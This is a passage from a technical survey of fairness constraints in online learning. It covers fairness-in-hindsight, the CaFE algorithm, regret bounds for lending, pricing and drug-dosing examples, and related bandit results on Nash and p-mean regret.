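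The same condition can apply to the decisions in the two-model example, again with W = 1,000 and γ = 0.05. A learner that starts at 0.5 and identifies the model after 25 people can then move by 0.05 every 1,000 people. It reaches the best decision after about 9,000 people, with a total regret of about 2,300 however long the horizon. So in this example the window makes regret constant instead of linear, but identical people who arrive 9,000 places apart may receive 0.5 and 1, or 0.5 and 0.

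The theorem bounds the number of observations the learner needs, not its regret. It assumes that the learner sees the correct answer in every round, but a lender doesn't see it for applicants it refuses. Heidari and Krause also tested their algorithm by predicting violent crime rates for 1,994 American communities, where the assumption about fair rules fails. The algorithm's errors grew as the window became longer or the slack smaller, and the slack had the stronger effect. The standard method, without the constraint, broke the rule even between neighbouring predictions unless the slack was above 0.8. They judged the fair version's accuracy comparable to the standard method's.

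Salem and colleagues report that later work on pricing also uses windows, for example by requiring each customer segment's price to stay close to its prices over the past k periods. Heidari and Krause argue that any workable definition must limit how much decisions from the distant past affect later ones, and suggest a gradual discount as an alternative to a fixed window.

Gupta and Kamble disagree about which requirement to relax. Their alternative needs no choice of window length and keeps every past decision in force as a minimum, but it allows later decisions to be more favourable.

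## 2018 to 2021: letting decisions become more favourable over time

Gupta and Kamble proposed this alternative, fairness-in-hindsight, in December 2018. It keeps only half of the condition that forces linear regret. A learner must still treat each new person at least roughly as well as it treated similar people before, but it may treat later people better.

### One side of the Lipschitz condition

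As before, a higher decision is better for the person. A learner satisfies fairness-in-hindsight if

x_t ≥ x_s − K · d(c_t, c_s) for all rounds s ≤ t.

Fairness-across-time also limits how far x_t may rise above x_s, but fairness-in-hindsight drops this limit. Suppose K = 0.5 and a bank lends 0.5 to its first applicant. An applicant of another type at distance 0.4 must then receive at least 0.3 and may receive up to 1. If the bank lends this second applicant 0.9, every later applicant of the first type must receive at least 0.7.

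Two people of the same type are at distance zero, so the later one must get a decision at least as high as the earlier one's. The learner can therefore raise its decisions for a type if they were too low, but can never lower them if they were too high.

This freedom barely helps a learner that already knows the utility model. Gupta and Kamble show that such a learner's total utility is still at most T · U_K + 2BC, the same limit as under fairness-across-time. The earlier proof still applies because decisions for each type can only rise, which limits the total gain over the cautious rule to 2B per type. Any large difference between the two fairness rules must therefore come from learning.

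### Precedents and past prices

Gupta and Kamble argue that societies already use this kind of fairness. In many legal systems, courts must follow earlier rulings in similar cases. A new ruling changes how courts decide later cases but seldom reopens old ones. The analogy is loose, because a precedent can also stop a court from being more lenient. But the law often starts strict on a new issue and relaxes later, as when legislators decriminalise something.

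Prices are a closer match. Gupta and Kamble cite 2003 research by Bolton, Warlop and Alba, who found that customers judge a price by comparing it with past prices. Customers see an increase as unfair unless higher costs justify it, and they tend to underestimate those costs. Shops commonly cut the prices of goods that sell badly. Salem and colleagues cite a 2020 lawsuit that accused Amazon of price gouging during the pandemic, after it raised prices of essential goods by more than 450%.

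The rule protects people only at the moment of decision. On the day a bank decides, it can show an applicant that no similar person has received a much larger loan, but a year later similar people may be receiving ten times as much.

### Cautious Fair Exploration

The algorithm of Gupta and Kamble, Cautious Fair Exploration or CaFE, uses this one-sided freedom. It starts with decisions so low that it will probably never need to lower them. The learner knows the horizon T, the constant K and a finite list of utility models that includes the true one. It chooses a small number ε and proceeds as follows:

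1. Give every person the decision ε, whatever their type.
2. After each outcome, add up the evidence so far for every pair of models on the list. This total is the log-likelihood ratio.
3. Go back to step 1 until one model's ratio against each of its rivals has reached log T at some point.
4. Treat this model as true. Find the Lipschitz rule that earns the most under it, among rules that give every type at least ε, and use this rule for everyone who arrives from then on.

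For example, a bank in a new market may know only the age of its applicants and be unsure whether younger or older people default more often. It lends everyone a small amount until it learns this from their repayments. Then it lends more to the safer age groups and continues to lend at least the small amount to the others.

The learner never returns to step 1, even if later outcomes suggest that it chose the wrong model.

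### Why every decision is fair

During exploration, everyone receives ε, so no one is treated worse than someone who arrived earlier. After exploration, the learner applies one fixed Lipschitz rule, so the decisions for any two people in this phase differ by no more than the Lipschitz condition allows. Anyone who arrives after exploration receives at least ε, so they are treated no worse than the people who arrived during it.

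This argument does not depend on the outcomes or the list of models. As long as its similarity metric is correct, CaFE therefore satisfies fairness-in-hindsight with certainty, even if it chooses the wrong model or the true model is missing from the list. The merit-based guarantees of Joseph and colleagues hold only with high probability, because they depend on estimates of people's merit.

### How much a small decision reveals

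Exploration lasts until the evidence reaches log T, so its length depends on how much the outcome of a small decision reveals. Gupta and Kamble measure this with a function L(x). For each pair of models, they average the KL divergence between the two at decision x over the types of people, weighted by how common each type is. L(x) is the smallest of these averages, so it describes the pair that is hardest to tell apart. With two candidate models, exploration takes about log T / L(ε) rounds.

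The regret bound assumes that L(x) does not shrink too fast as x approaches zero. For small x it must be at least a · x^M, for some constants a > 0 and M ≥ 0. The larger M is, the less the learner finds out from small decisions. Three kinds of lending show the difference:

- If the size of a loan has no effect on whether the borrower repays, a tiny loan reveals as much as a large one. L(x) is then constant, and M = 0.
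- If x is the probability of approving a loan of fixed size, the bank learns something only when it approves. L(x) is then proportional to x, and M = 1.
- If almost everyone repays a small loan, differences between borrowers show only in larger ones. Outcomes in the two-model example behave like this. There L(x) is about 2x² for small x, so M = 2.

If decisions below some level reveal nothing, no value of M satisfies the assumption. Gupta and Kamble note that regret can then be linear again.

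The bound needs two more technical conditions. Mean utility must change by at most R times the change in the decision, for some constant R, and the probability of the rarest outcome must not shrink faster than some power of x. Without the second condition, a single very surprising outcome could push the evidence far past log T, and the estimate of how long exploration lasts would no longer hold.

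### Choosing ε

A small ε makes exploration long, and a large ε leaves a large permanent loss.

During exploration, the learner loses at most R per round, because no decision is more than 1 away from the best one. If L(ε) is about a · ε^M, the total loss during exploration is at most about R · log T / (a · ε^M) for two models. With more than two models, this bound is multiplied by the number of models the learner must rule out.

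After exploration, the learner can't choose any decision below ε. Raising every decision below ε in the best fair rule to exactly ε gives a rule that is still Lipschitz. No decision moves by more than ε, so the new rule loses at most Rε per round, and at most RεT over the whole horizon.

The learner may also settle on the wrong model. If model A is true, the expected likelihood ratio of a rival B to A stays at 1 however many outcomes arrive, so by a standard inequality the probability that the ratio ever reaches T is at most 1/T. Such a mistake adds at most RT to regret, so each wrong model on the list adds at most R to expected regret.

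Leaving out constants, regret is therefore at most of order

log T / ε^M + εT.

Ignoring the logarithm, the two terms are equal when ε^(M+1) = 1/T, which gives

ε = T^(−1/(M+1)) and regret of order T^(M/(M+1)) · log T.

This is sublinear for every M. When M = 0, ε is 1/T, the permanent loss is at most R in total, and regret is of order log T. The table shows these quantities for a million decisions, again omitting constants.

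| M | ε | T^(M/(M+1)) | With the factor log T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1 | 13.8 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 13,800 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 138,000 |
| 3 | 0.032 | 31,600 | 437,000 |

Gupta and Kamble also prove that no learner that satisfies the rule can improve on the exponent of T. They leave open whether regret must grow in proportion to the number of models when M is above 0. When M = 0, a sharper argument removes this factor in the long run. CaFE must be given T in advance, because both ε and the level of evidence depend on it.

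### The two-model example under CaFE

In the two-model example, the mean utility of decision x is x under model A and −x under model B. CaFE sets ε = 0.01 for a million decisions. At x = 0.01, the learner needs about 69,000 people to tell which model is correct.

If A is true, the learner loses 0.99 on each of these people, about 68,000 in total, and nothing afterwards. If B is true, switching to 0 after exploration would be best, but the learner can't go below 0.01, so it loses 0.01 on every person, or 10,000 in total. The table gives the same calculation for other values of ε.

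| ε | People in the exploration phase | Regret under A | Regret under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | all 1,000,000 | 999,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 69,000 | 68,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.019 | 19,000 | 19,000 | 19,000 |
| 0.1 | 690 | 620 | 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 13 | 500,000 |

The value 0.01 comes from a formula that ignores the logarithm and the constant 2. The best ε for this example is about 0.019, which lowers the worst-case regret to about 19,000. For a billion decisions, the best ε is about 0.0022, and the average loss per decision falls from 0.019 to 0.0022.

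Under fairness-across-time, worst-case regret is at least T/2, or 500,000. CaFE reduces this to 68,000 with the standard ε and to 19,000 with the best ε. Without any fairness rule, regret is at most 1, because the learner can try x = 1 once and then reverse it. Under fairness-in-hindsight, the same trial under model B would commit the learner to x = 1 for everyone, resulting in a regret of a million.

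Gupta and Kamble point out that if the best rule under every model gives each type at least some known amount x*, the learner can explore at x* without any permanent loss. Suppose a law set a minimum decision of 0.2 in the two-model example. At x = 0.2, about 170 people are enough to identify the model. The learner's regret, compared with the best decision the law allows, would then be about 136 under A and zero under B.

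### The finite list of models

The regret bound holds only if the true utility model is one of the learner's candidates. A bank may be confident about the general form of its payoffs, but it can rarely narrow the possibilities to a handful. If it considers only default rates of 5% and 15% and the real rate is 9%, the bound does not apply.

Gupta and Kamble regard the finite list of possible models as a simplification that makes the main ideas easier to see. They expect cautious exploration to give sublinear regret with infinitely many models too, but say that reaching the best rates may require new algorithms. They suggest personalised pricing as a test case, where the probability that a customer accepts a price depends on the customer's features through unknown coefficients. Salem and colleagues later replaced the list with unknown smooth curves.

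The theory also assumes the utility model and the metric stay the same. If a recession makes borrowers riskier, a bank that has raised its loans cannot lower them under this rule. Gupta and Kamble say their results do not apply in such cases. They are optimistic that the methods of Gillen and colleagues and of Bechavod and colleagues, which learn a metric from objections, could be combined with CaFE, but they do not work this out.

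### People who arrive early

If model A is true and ε is 0.01, the first 69,000 people receive 0.01 and everyone after them receives 1. People who know this may prefer to wait. If many do, exploration takes longer, because it ends only after enough people have accepted a small decision.

*Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (2018) considers a similar situation, in which several decision-makers face the same bandit problem and can see each other's results. If at least one of them experiments enough, as standard algorithms do, another can use its results to keep its own regret constant, however long the horizon.

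Gupta and Kamble reply that people usually can't wait long, since a loan is often for something urgent. If everyone can delay only within a limited window, CaFE performs as before. This reply is most convincing when exploration is long. A bank with 100 applicants a day would explore for almost two years at ε = 0.01, but for only a week at ε = 0.1, and many applicants could wait a week. Gupta and Kamble acknowledge that waiting may be harder for some people than for others, and that this may be related to their creditworthiness. They leave that case open.

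Members of some groups may also tend to arrive earlier than others. For example, when a bank starts a new loan programme, the first applicants may be those in the greatest financial need, and some groups may be over-represented among them. These groups would then receive most of the small loans. Gupta and Kamble think a learner is unlikely to find good decisions in this situation while satisfying both fairness-in-hindsight and a group fairness condition.

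Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, study how a learner distributes the regret from experimenting between groups. Their simplest example has two equally common groups of patients, A and B. Both can receive treatment 1, only A can receive treatment 2, and only B can receive treatment 3. Suppose the average benefits of the three treatments are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The learner must try treatment 1 often enough to establish that it is worse than the others. Each trial adds regret of 0.1 if the patient is in A and 0.5 if the patient is in B, so total regret is lowest if only members of A take part in the trials. Group A then gains nothing from learning together with B, while B has no regret.

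Baek and Farias instead measure how much less regret each group has than if it had learned alone. Their policy maximises the product of these gains, so no group can end up with nothing. With G groups, the total gain is still at least of order 1/√G of the largest possible one. They tested the policy on data for warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose varies up to tenfold between patients. It spread the gains more evenly across race and age groups, with only a small increase in total regret. But they assume that every group keeps arriving throughout, so the learner can choose whom to experiment on. CaFE gives the same decision to everyone who arrives during exploration, so if one group arrives first, that group bears the regret from exploration.

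### Averaging welfare over everyone who arrives

Ordinary regret adds up losses, so it treats a small loss for many people like a severe loss for a few. Barman, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits*, change the way of averaging. They consider a clinical trial in which each of T patients receives one of k drugs. Let m_t be the expected reward of the patient in round t, before the algorithm's random choices and the earlier results are known, and let μ* be the mean reward of the best drug. The Nash regret is

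μ* − (m_1 · m_2 · … · m_T)^(1/T).

The subtracted term is the geometric mean of the patients' expected rewards, which economists call Nash social welfare. It is never larger than the ordinary average, and a few very low values lower it sharply. Nash regret measures loss per person, so a rate of √(k/T) corresponds to total regret of √(kT).

UCB can do very badly by this measure. Barman and colleagues construct a case with one drug that always works and another that almost never does. UCB gives the bad drug to at least log T of the T patients, which is about 14 when T is a million. Their expected rewards are so close to zero that the geometric mean over all patients is at most 1/T. The Nash regret is therefore at least 1 − 1/T, although the ordinary average reward is close to 1.

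Their own algorithm first chooses drugs at random, so every patient has at least a 1/k chance of the best drug and an expected reward of at least μ*/k, although some will still receive a bad drug. After this phase, the algorithm works like UCB, except that a drug's confidence interval is narrower when its average reward is low, so the algorithm adds less to the estimated reward of a drug that has almost never worked. The Nash regret is at most of order √(k log T / T), which is close to the best possible rate even for ordinary regret.

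Krishna, John and colleagues (2024), in *p-Mean Regret for Stochastic Bandits*, extend this idea to a whole family of averages. The p-mean of the expected rewards is

( (m_1^p + … + m_T^p) / T )^(1/p),

and the p-mean regret is μ* minus this value. With p = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. Negative values of p give more and more weight to the people who are worst off, until only the lowest expected reward counts.

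If A is true, the decision x is also the learner's mean payoff, so the two-model example can show the effect. Suppose CaFE gives 0.01 to exactly 69,000 of the million people and 1 to the rest. The best possible value is 1 in every row.

| p | p-mean | p-mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| −1 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| −2 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

CaFE is fair in hindsight but does badly on these measures when p is low. The measures are based on a different idea of fairness, which doesn't require similar people to receive similar decisions and lets a learner reverse a decision at any time. They also assume that the learner's payoff is the person's benefit and that no option has a negative mean. Clinical trials can meet these assumptions, but loans often don't. Under model B, what is good for the person is bad for the learner, so the p-mean regret has no meaning.

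### The cost of giving more weight to the worst off

For negative p, researchers write q = −p, so a higher q is a stricter standard. Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury (2025), in *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits*, showed that random choice followed by ordinary UCB has p-mean regret of order k^((q+1)/2) / √T, up to logarithms and a factor that depends on q. Their analysis removed Krishna and colleagues' assumption that every option's mean exceeds a certain minimum. The only known lower bound was still √(k/T), the rate for ordinary regret.

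Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, closed this gap in July 2026. For every fixed q above 0 and non-negative means, they prove that the minimax regret is of order

σ · √( k^max(1, q) / T ),

up to logarithmic factors, where σ measures the size of the random noise in the rewards. For q up to 1, the stricter standard does not change the rate. Above 1, the rate rises from √(k/T) to √(k^q/T). The table shows this for ten options, a million people and σ = 1, without constants and logarithms.

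| q | Guarantee from 2025 | Minimax rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.032 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

The lower bound uses a problem in which one option has a small positive mean μ and all others have mean zero. At first the learner chooses the good option with probability about 1/k. Each person's expected reward is then about μ/k, which adds a penalty of order k^q to the p-mean. The learner gets information only when it chooses the good option, so it needs about σ²/μ² rounds before it can noticeably raise this probability, for example from 2/k to 4/k. The total penalty is at least of order k^q · σ²/μ², and the worst value of μ gives the rate above.

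Random choice has higher regret because it keeps the probability of each option at 1/k until it is clear which option is good, which takes about k times as long. The algorithm in *Price of Fairness in Bandits* puts the options in a random order and tries the earlier ones more often, so it soon collects a lot of data on a few of them. Once the data show with high confidence that some option has a positive mean, the algorithm handles people in pairs. A coin toss decides which person gets the next option to be tested and which gets the best confirmed option. This raises everyone's expected reward while the search continues.

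The minimax rate holds for a fixed q. If q grows as fast as T log T, where T is the horizon, the p-mean is practically determined by the worst-off person. Krishna and colleagues note that no learner can then make the regret vanish, even with only two options. The first person arrives before there is any evidence, so the learner can't guarantee that person more than an even chance of the better option.

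## Why the remaining regret cannot be avoided when decisions cannot be reversed

CaFE's regret is of order T^(M/(M+1)), up to a logarithmic factor, where M describes how fast outcomes become uninformative as decisions shrink. Gupta and Kamble prove that no learner satisfying fairness-in-hindsight can have a smaller exponent in general. As Salem and colleagues put it, an algorithm that overshoots the best decision cannot backtrack. To be safe in case the pessimistic model is true, a learner must therefore gather strong evidence before raising any decision, and it must do so at low decisions, where each outcome reveals little.

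### A family of hard problems

For each M above 0, Gupta and Kamble construct a problem with one type of person, so fairness-in-hindsight means decisions never decrease. Decision x has mean utility x under model A and −x under model B. Its payoff is either +x^(1−M/2) or −x^(1−M/2), and the positive payoff has probability (1 + x^(M/2))/2 under A and (1 − x^(M/2))/2 under B. Setting M = 2 gives the earlier two-model example.

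For small x, the KL divergence between the models is close to 2x^M. The table shows what the learner observes at x = 0.01, where the mean utility under A is 0.01 in every row.

| M | Payoff | Chance of a positive payoff under A | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.1 | 55% | 0.02 |
| 2 | ±1 | 50.5% | 0.0002 |
| 3 | ±10 | 50.05% | 0.000002 |
| 4 | ±100 | 50.005% | 0.00000002 |

When M exceeds 2, payoffs grow without limit as decisions approach zero. With M = 4, a decision of 0.0001 brings a gain or a loss of 10,000.

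### Moving a probability from one model to the other

The proof compares how the same learner behaves under A and under B. Let Λ be the evidence for A over B that the learner has collected, measured as before by the log-likelihood ratio. For any event E that depends only on these observations and the learner's own random choices,

P_B(E) = E_A[ 1_E · exp(−Λ) ],

where 1_E is 1 if E happens and 0 otherwise, and E_A is the average under model A. This is the change-of-measure identity. It gives the probability of an event under B as an average over what happens under A, with each course of events weighted by how much less (or more) probable it is under B.

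Suppose a learner in the two-model example chooses 0.5 until three outcomes in a row are positive, then switches permanently to 1. The probability that the first three outcomes are all positive is 42% under A and 1.6% under B. The ratio is 27, so Λ is log 27, or about 3.3. If B is true, the learner therefore has a 1.6% chance of making an irreversible mistake after three people. Over a million decisions, this alone adds about 15,600 to its expected regret.

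In general, if a learner raises decisions when Λ is at most g, the probability that it does so under B is at least exp(−g) times the probability under A. The 2019 paper *Pure Exploration with Multiple Correct Answers* (2019) contains a short inequality that also covers stronger evidence:

P_A(E) ≤ exp(g) · P_B(E) + P_A(Λ > g).

Let E be the event that the learner raises decisions early. A learner that does well under B must keep P_B(E) small, which limits the first term. The second term is small if strong evidence rarely arrives early.

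Researchers have long used this method for ordinary bandits. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, use it to prove the log T lower bound of Lai and Robbins (1985). In September 2026, *Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms* applied a version of it to problems in which several options are equally good.

### The proof in two parts

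Gupta and Kamble consider learners whose regret under both models grows more slowly than T^α for every α above M/(M+1). They choose a small number η > 0 and a threshold

τ = T^(−1/(M+1) + η),

which is slightly above the decision at which CaFE explores. They then ask whether, under model A, the learner can raise its decisions to τ within the first

n = η · log T / (2L(τ))

rounds, where L(τ) is the KL divergence between the models at decision τ.

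**A good learner rarely raises decisions on weak evidence.** Suppose that, under A, the learner reaches τ within n rounds with evidence of at most (3η/4) · log T, and that this happens with probability q. By the change-of-measure identity, it happens under B with probability at least q · T^(−3η/4). Under B, the learner then loses at least τ on every later decision, and n is small compared with T. Its expected regret under B is therefore at least about

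q · T^(−3η/4) · τT = q · T^(M/(M+1) + η/4).

This would grow faster than the regret Gupta and Kamble allow, unless q tends to zero.

While decisions stay below τ, the learner is unlikely to gather strong evidence within n rounds. Each outcome adds at most L(τ) to the evidence on average, so the expected total over n rounds is at most (η/2) · log T. To exceed (3η/4) · log T, the evidence must exceed its expected value by more than (η/4) · log T. Its variance is at most of order log T, so its random fluctuations are at most of order √(log T), and the probability of such a large deviation tends to zero.

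Under A, the learner therefore keeps its decisions below τ for at least n rounds, with probability tending to 1, and loses almost 1 in each. Since L(τ) is about 2τ^M, its regret under A is at least of order

η · T^(M/(M+1) − Mη) · log T.

The number η can be as small as one likes, so the exponent can be as close to M/(M+1) as one likes.

### What the lower bound does and does not exclude

The proposition applies to any sequence of fair learners, one for each horizon T, whose regret under both models is below T^α for every α > M/(M+1) when T is large enough. The regret of such a sequence under A must exceed T^β for every β < M/(M+1). Therefore, no sequence of fair learners can have regret of order T^β under both models for any such β.

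A learner may still have lower regret under one model if it has higher regret under the other. With M = 2, a learner that explores at T^(−0.4) instead of T^(−1/3) has regret of order T^0.6 under B and T^0.8 under A, up to logarithmic factors. The proposition also does not settle whether the factor log T in CaFE's guarantee is necessary when M is above 0.

The result concerns growth rates and gives no number for a realistic horizon. With M = 2 and η = 0.1, the proof bounds the probability of a lucky run by about 160/log T, which is below 1 only when T exceeds 10^69 decisions.

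For the two-model example, a direct calculation gives a usable figure. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, a standard result, states that for any event E,

P_A(not E) + P_B(E) ≥ ½ · exp(−KL),

where KL is the divergence between the two models over everything the learner has seen. Let E be the event that decisions reach 0.0044 within the first 8,700 of a million people. Before that, the observations have a total KL divergence of at most about 0.34, so the two probabilities add up to at least 0.36. If the learner fails to raise its decisions under A, it loses at least 8,660. If it does raise them under B, it loses at least 4,360. Its regret R under the worse model must then satisfy R/8,660 + R/4,360 ≥ 0.36, which makes R at least about 1,000.

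The same calculation gives a lower bound of about 0.1 · T^(2/3) for any long horizon T. For a million decisions, the smallest possible worst-case regret under fairness-in-hindsight is therefore between about 1,000 and the 19,000 that CaFE achieves with the best ε.

### Which exponents a lender could face

If payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and the mean utilities are x and −x, then by Pinsker's inequality the KL divergence is at least 2x². M is then at most 2, so the exponent is at most 2/3. The higher exponents in the family rely on very large payoffs from very small decisions.

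A lender that chooses the size of its loans may be even better off. Gupta and Kamble worry that small loans are uninformative because almost everyone repays them, but such loans are profitable under every model if the bank loses at most x on a loan of size x and earns βx when the borrower repays. The bank can then explore without a permanent loss by offering the smallest loan size that is best for anyone under any model.

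Suppose instead that there is only one type of applicant, and that the largest loan is best under one model while no loan is best under the other. If mean utility is concave in loan size, then for any loan, however small, the default rate must be below break-even by a fixed margin under the first model and at or above break-even under the second. Even tiny loans therefore help distinguish the two models, and M is 0.

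### When low decisions stay informative

Gupta and Kamble also show that a learner cannot always avoid regret of order log T when M = 0. In their second problem, the payoff is x · F, where F is +1 with probability 3/4 under A and 1/4 under B, and −1 otherwise. The mean utility is therefore x/2 under A and −x/2 under B. The learner sees F after any decision above zero, however small, but learns nothing from x = 0. The KL divergence between A and B is 0.55 per observation of F.

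If a fair learner's regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T under both models, the learner must collect nearly log T of evidence before it raises decisions noticeably. This takes about log T / 0.55 rounds. For a million decisions, that is about 25 rounds with a loss of nearly 0.5 each, for a total regret of about 13.

A learner without the fairness rule has bounded regret on this problem. Gupta and Kamble's learner chooses 1 for the first person. After that, it chooses 1 in round t if the average of F so far is at least zero, and exp(−t) otherwise. Under A, an unlucky start may lead it to make a tiny decision, but it still sees F and soon returns to 1. Under B, it can drop from 1 to almost zero as soon as the average turns negative. Its expected regret is at most 0.5 under A and about 1.6 under B, for any horizon.

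Bounded regret is also possible in some other problems where one unknown parameter determines all payoffs. According to *A Unified Approach to Translate Classical Bandit Algorithms* (2018), an unconstrained learner can achieve it if observations of the best option are enough to rule out all the others. The classic log T bound applies when the learner has to keep trying an inferior option because nothing else provides information about it. The fair learner gets information from every person, and its log T regret comes from having to delay acting on that information.

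### When linear regret returns

Gupta and Kamble note that regret can be linear again if low decisions reveal nothing. Suppose the best decision is 0 under one model and 1 under the other, and every decision from 0 to δ gives the same distribution of outcomes under both. To have sublinear regret when 0 is best, a learner must spend nearly the whole horizon below δ. It learns nothing from these decisions, so it behaves the same way when 1 is best, and its regret is then linear.

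If there is only one type of person and mean utility is concave, as Gupta and Kamble assume elsewhere in the paper, this cannot happen. Models that agree on the outcomes of all decisions up to δ also agree on mean utility over that range. If 0 is best under one model, mean utility does not rise between 0 and δ under either model. A concave curve that does not rise at the start never rises later, so 0 is best under both.

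Linear regret can return if the mean utility first falls and then rises. Suppose it is −x under both models up to x = 0.1. Beyond that, it keeps falling under B, but under A it rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 1. The learner has to go above 0.1 to see any difference, and under B it then loses more than 0.1 on every later person. Over a million decisions, this loss is about 100,000 if the learner goes above 0.1 immediately. Waiting at 0 first reduces the loss under B by 0.1 per person, but loses 1 per person under A. The best compromise is to wait for about 91,000 people, which still leaves a worst-case regret of about 91,000.

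Chen (2021), in *Multi-armed Bandit Requiring Monotone Arm Sequences*, uses two curves that coincide up to x = 0.5 to prove that a learner whose decisions can only rise has worst-case regret of at least T/4. Outside fairness problems, irreversible choices also cause regret that grows linearly with T. In a resource allocation problem from *Online Resource Allocation with an Endogenous Markov State* (2026), the process must enter one class of states permanently before the learner has observed enough requests. Under one of two possible demand patterns, regret is at least (1 − ε)(T − 1)/8, where ε can be any number between 0 and 1.

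### Refusals and randomised approval

One-sided feedback is a common case in which the learner gets no information from making the lowest decision. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) formalises it for a learner that can choose the order in which it judges cases but still gets no feedback when it predicts 0.

Suppose a bank can only approve or refuse a loan of fixed size, and all applicants are of one type, with a default rate of either 5% or 15%. As before, the bank earns 0.045 of the loan amount at the lower rate and loses 0.065 at the higher one. It learns nothing from refusals, and after one approval, fairness-in-hindsight requires it to approve everyone. It can therefore only choose when to start lending, without evidence about the default rate. Its worst-case regret over a million applicants is at least about 26,600 times the loan amount, the same as under fairness-across-time.

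The bank does much better if x is the probability of approval, as Gupta and Kamble suggest. The KL divergence between the two default rates is about 0.051 per loan, so the bank needs roughly 270 loans to reach odds of a million to one. If it approves 1.4% of applicants, this takes about 20,000 applicants. Its regret is about 900 times the size of the loan at either default rate. This loss comes from exploring if the rate is 5%, and from continuing to approve 1.4% of applicants if the rate is 15%. Here M = 1, and regret grows like √T, up to logarithms. Gupta and Kamble show that regret can fall to order log T if, under every model, the best fair rule approves each type with at least some positive probability.

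Other work on lending and similar decisions also favours some randomness. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, finds that a decision-maker who maximises long-run average reward should always keep a positive probability of acceptance. According to *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019), a learner can find the best policy from data gathered under any starting policy that gives everyone some chance of approval, so it does not have to toss a fair coin for each person, which would be unethical in decisions such as releasing defendants. In both papers, the learner may later reduce the probability of approval, which fairness-in-hindsight forbids.

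With randomised approval, the fairness guarantee covers only an applicant's chance of getting a loan. In the example, about 270 of the first 20,000 applicants receive a loan, even though all 20,000 are equally creditworthy.

### Why the learner must know the horizon

A learner that does not know the horizon T can usually restart its algorithm for longer and longer horizons, as the fair lender of Joseph and colleagues does. This is called the doubling trick. *What Doubling Tricks Can and Can't Do for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Besson and Kaufmann, 2018) shows that doubling the horizon each time increases regret of order √T by a constant factor of about 3.4. Doubling raises regret of order log T to at least order log² T, but horizons that grow much faster avoid this.

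Fairness-in-hindsight prevents the learner from restarting with a longer horizon, because it would have to lower its decisions. With M = 2, CaFE explores at 0.1 for a horizon of 1,000 and at 0.079 for a horizon of 2,000, so even a learner that was still exploring could not restart. A learner that had already raised its decisions to 1 would have to keep them there. Chen points out the same problem.

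No other method can replace the doubling trick, because how much evidence a learner should require depends on the horizon. In the second problem of Gupta and Kamble, suppose the learner explores at a negligible decision until positive outcomes outnumber negative ones by a fixed number, and then chooses 1.

| Lead required | Average rounds under A | Regret under A | Chance of a wrong raise under B | Regret under B over a million decisions |
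|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 1 in 27 | 18,500 |
| 6 | 12 | 6 | 1 in 729 | 690 |
| 13 | 26 | 13 | 1 in 1.6 million | 0.3 |

A learner that explores until it has a lead of 13 does well over a million decisions. But if only 25 people arrive, it will usually still be exploring at the last person, and will have lost about 0.5 on each of them under A. A lead of 3 would work well for 25 people but badly for a million.

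Gupta and Kamble turn this into a formal trade-off. They compare the horizon T with a much shorter one, log T / 0.55, which is about 25 when T is a million. Suppose the learner's regret under A over the short horizon is a vanishing fraction of log T. Each decision below 0.5 adds at least 0.25 to the regret under A, so the learner must raise its decisions past 0.5 very early, when its evidence is still a small fraction of log T. By the change-of-measure identity, it makes the same raise under B with a probability that shrinks more slowly than any negative power of T. After that raise, its regret under B grows by at least 0.25 per person, so its regret under B over the full horizon is at least of order T^α for every α < 1.

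A learner that follows one fixed rule forever, with no set horizon, has linear regret under one of the two models. If it never exceeds some level strictly between 0 and 1 under A, its regret under A is linear. Otherwise, under A it passes some positive level within a finite time with positive probability. No finite set of outcomes rules out B, so it also does this with positive probability under B, and its regret under B is linear because it can never go back.

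The loss per person can be tiny and still add up. Under B, a learner that waits for a lead of 13 loses an average of about 0.0000003 per decision, or about 310 over a billion decisions. If the number of decisions were known in advance to be a billion, the learner would wait for a lead of 19, and its regret would be about 19 under A and less than 1 under B.

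## 2021 to 2026: decisions that may move only one way, with an unknown utility curve

Gupta and Kamble assume that the learner can list every utility model that might be true. In 2021, researchers dropped this assumption for problems in which decisions may move in only one direction. The mean utility of each decision x between 0 and 1 is f(x), and the learner knows only general properties of the curve f, such as how steep it can be. Everyone is of the same type, so fairness-in-hindsight means that decisions may never fall.

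### Doses that rise and prices that fall

Chen's motivating applications are drug trials and pricing, not discrimination. In early trials of cancer drugs, doctors usually give each new group of patients a higher dose than the last, so that they can stop before many patients suffer serious side effects. Companies that launch a digital service often start with a free or cheap version and raise the price later, because loyal early customers would resent a price cut. Su Jia, Andrew Li and R. Ravi independently obtained many of the same results in 2021 for markdown pricing, where a shop may only cut its price.

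Fairness-in-hindsight allows price cuts and forbids price rises, so it matches the shop. A rule that only let prices rise would protect early customers instead of later ones. The mathematics is the same for both rules, because reversing the scale turns a falling price into a rising decision.

Chen makes two assumptions about the utility curve:

- The curve is Lipschitz, so its steepness never exceeds some constant c. Here the condition has nothing to do with treating similar people alike.
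- The curve has a single peak. Once it starts to fall, it never rises again. The top may be flat.

### Climbing in steps and testing each one

Chen's algorithm divides the range from 0 to 1 into K equal steps and climbs them like a ladder:

1. Choose the lowest level for m rounds.
2. Compute the average payoff at this level and a confidence interval around it.
3. If the upper end of this interval is below the lower end of the interval of some earlier level, stop climbing and choose the current level for all remaining rounds.
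4. Otherwise, move up one step, choose that level for m rounds, and go back to step 2.

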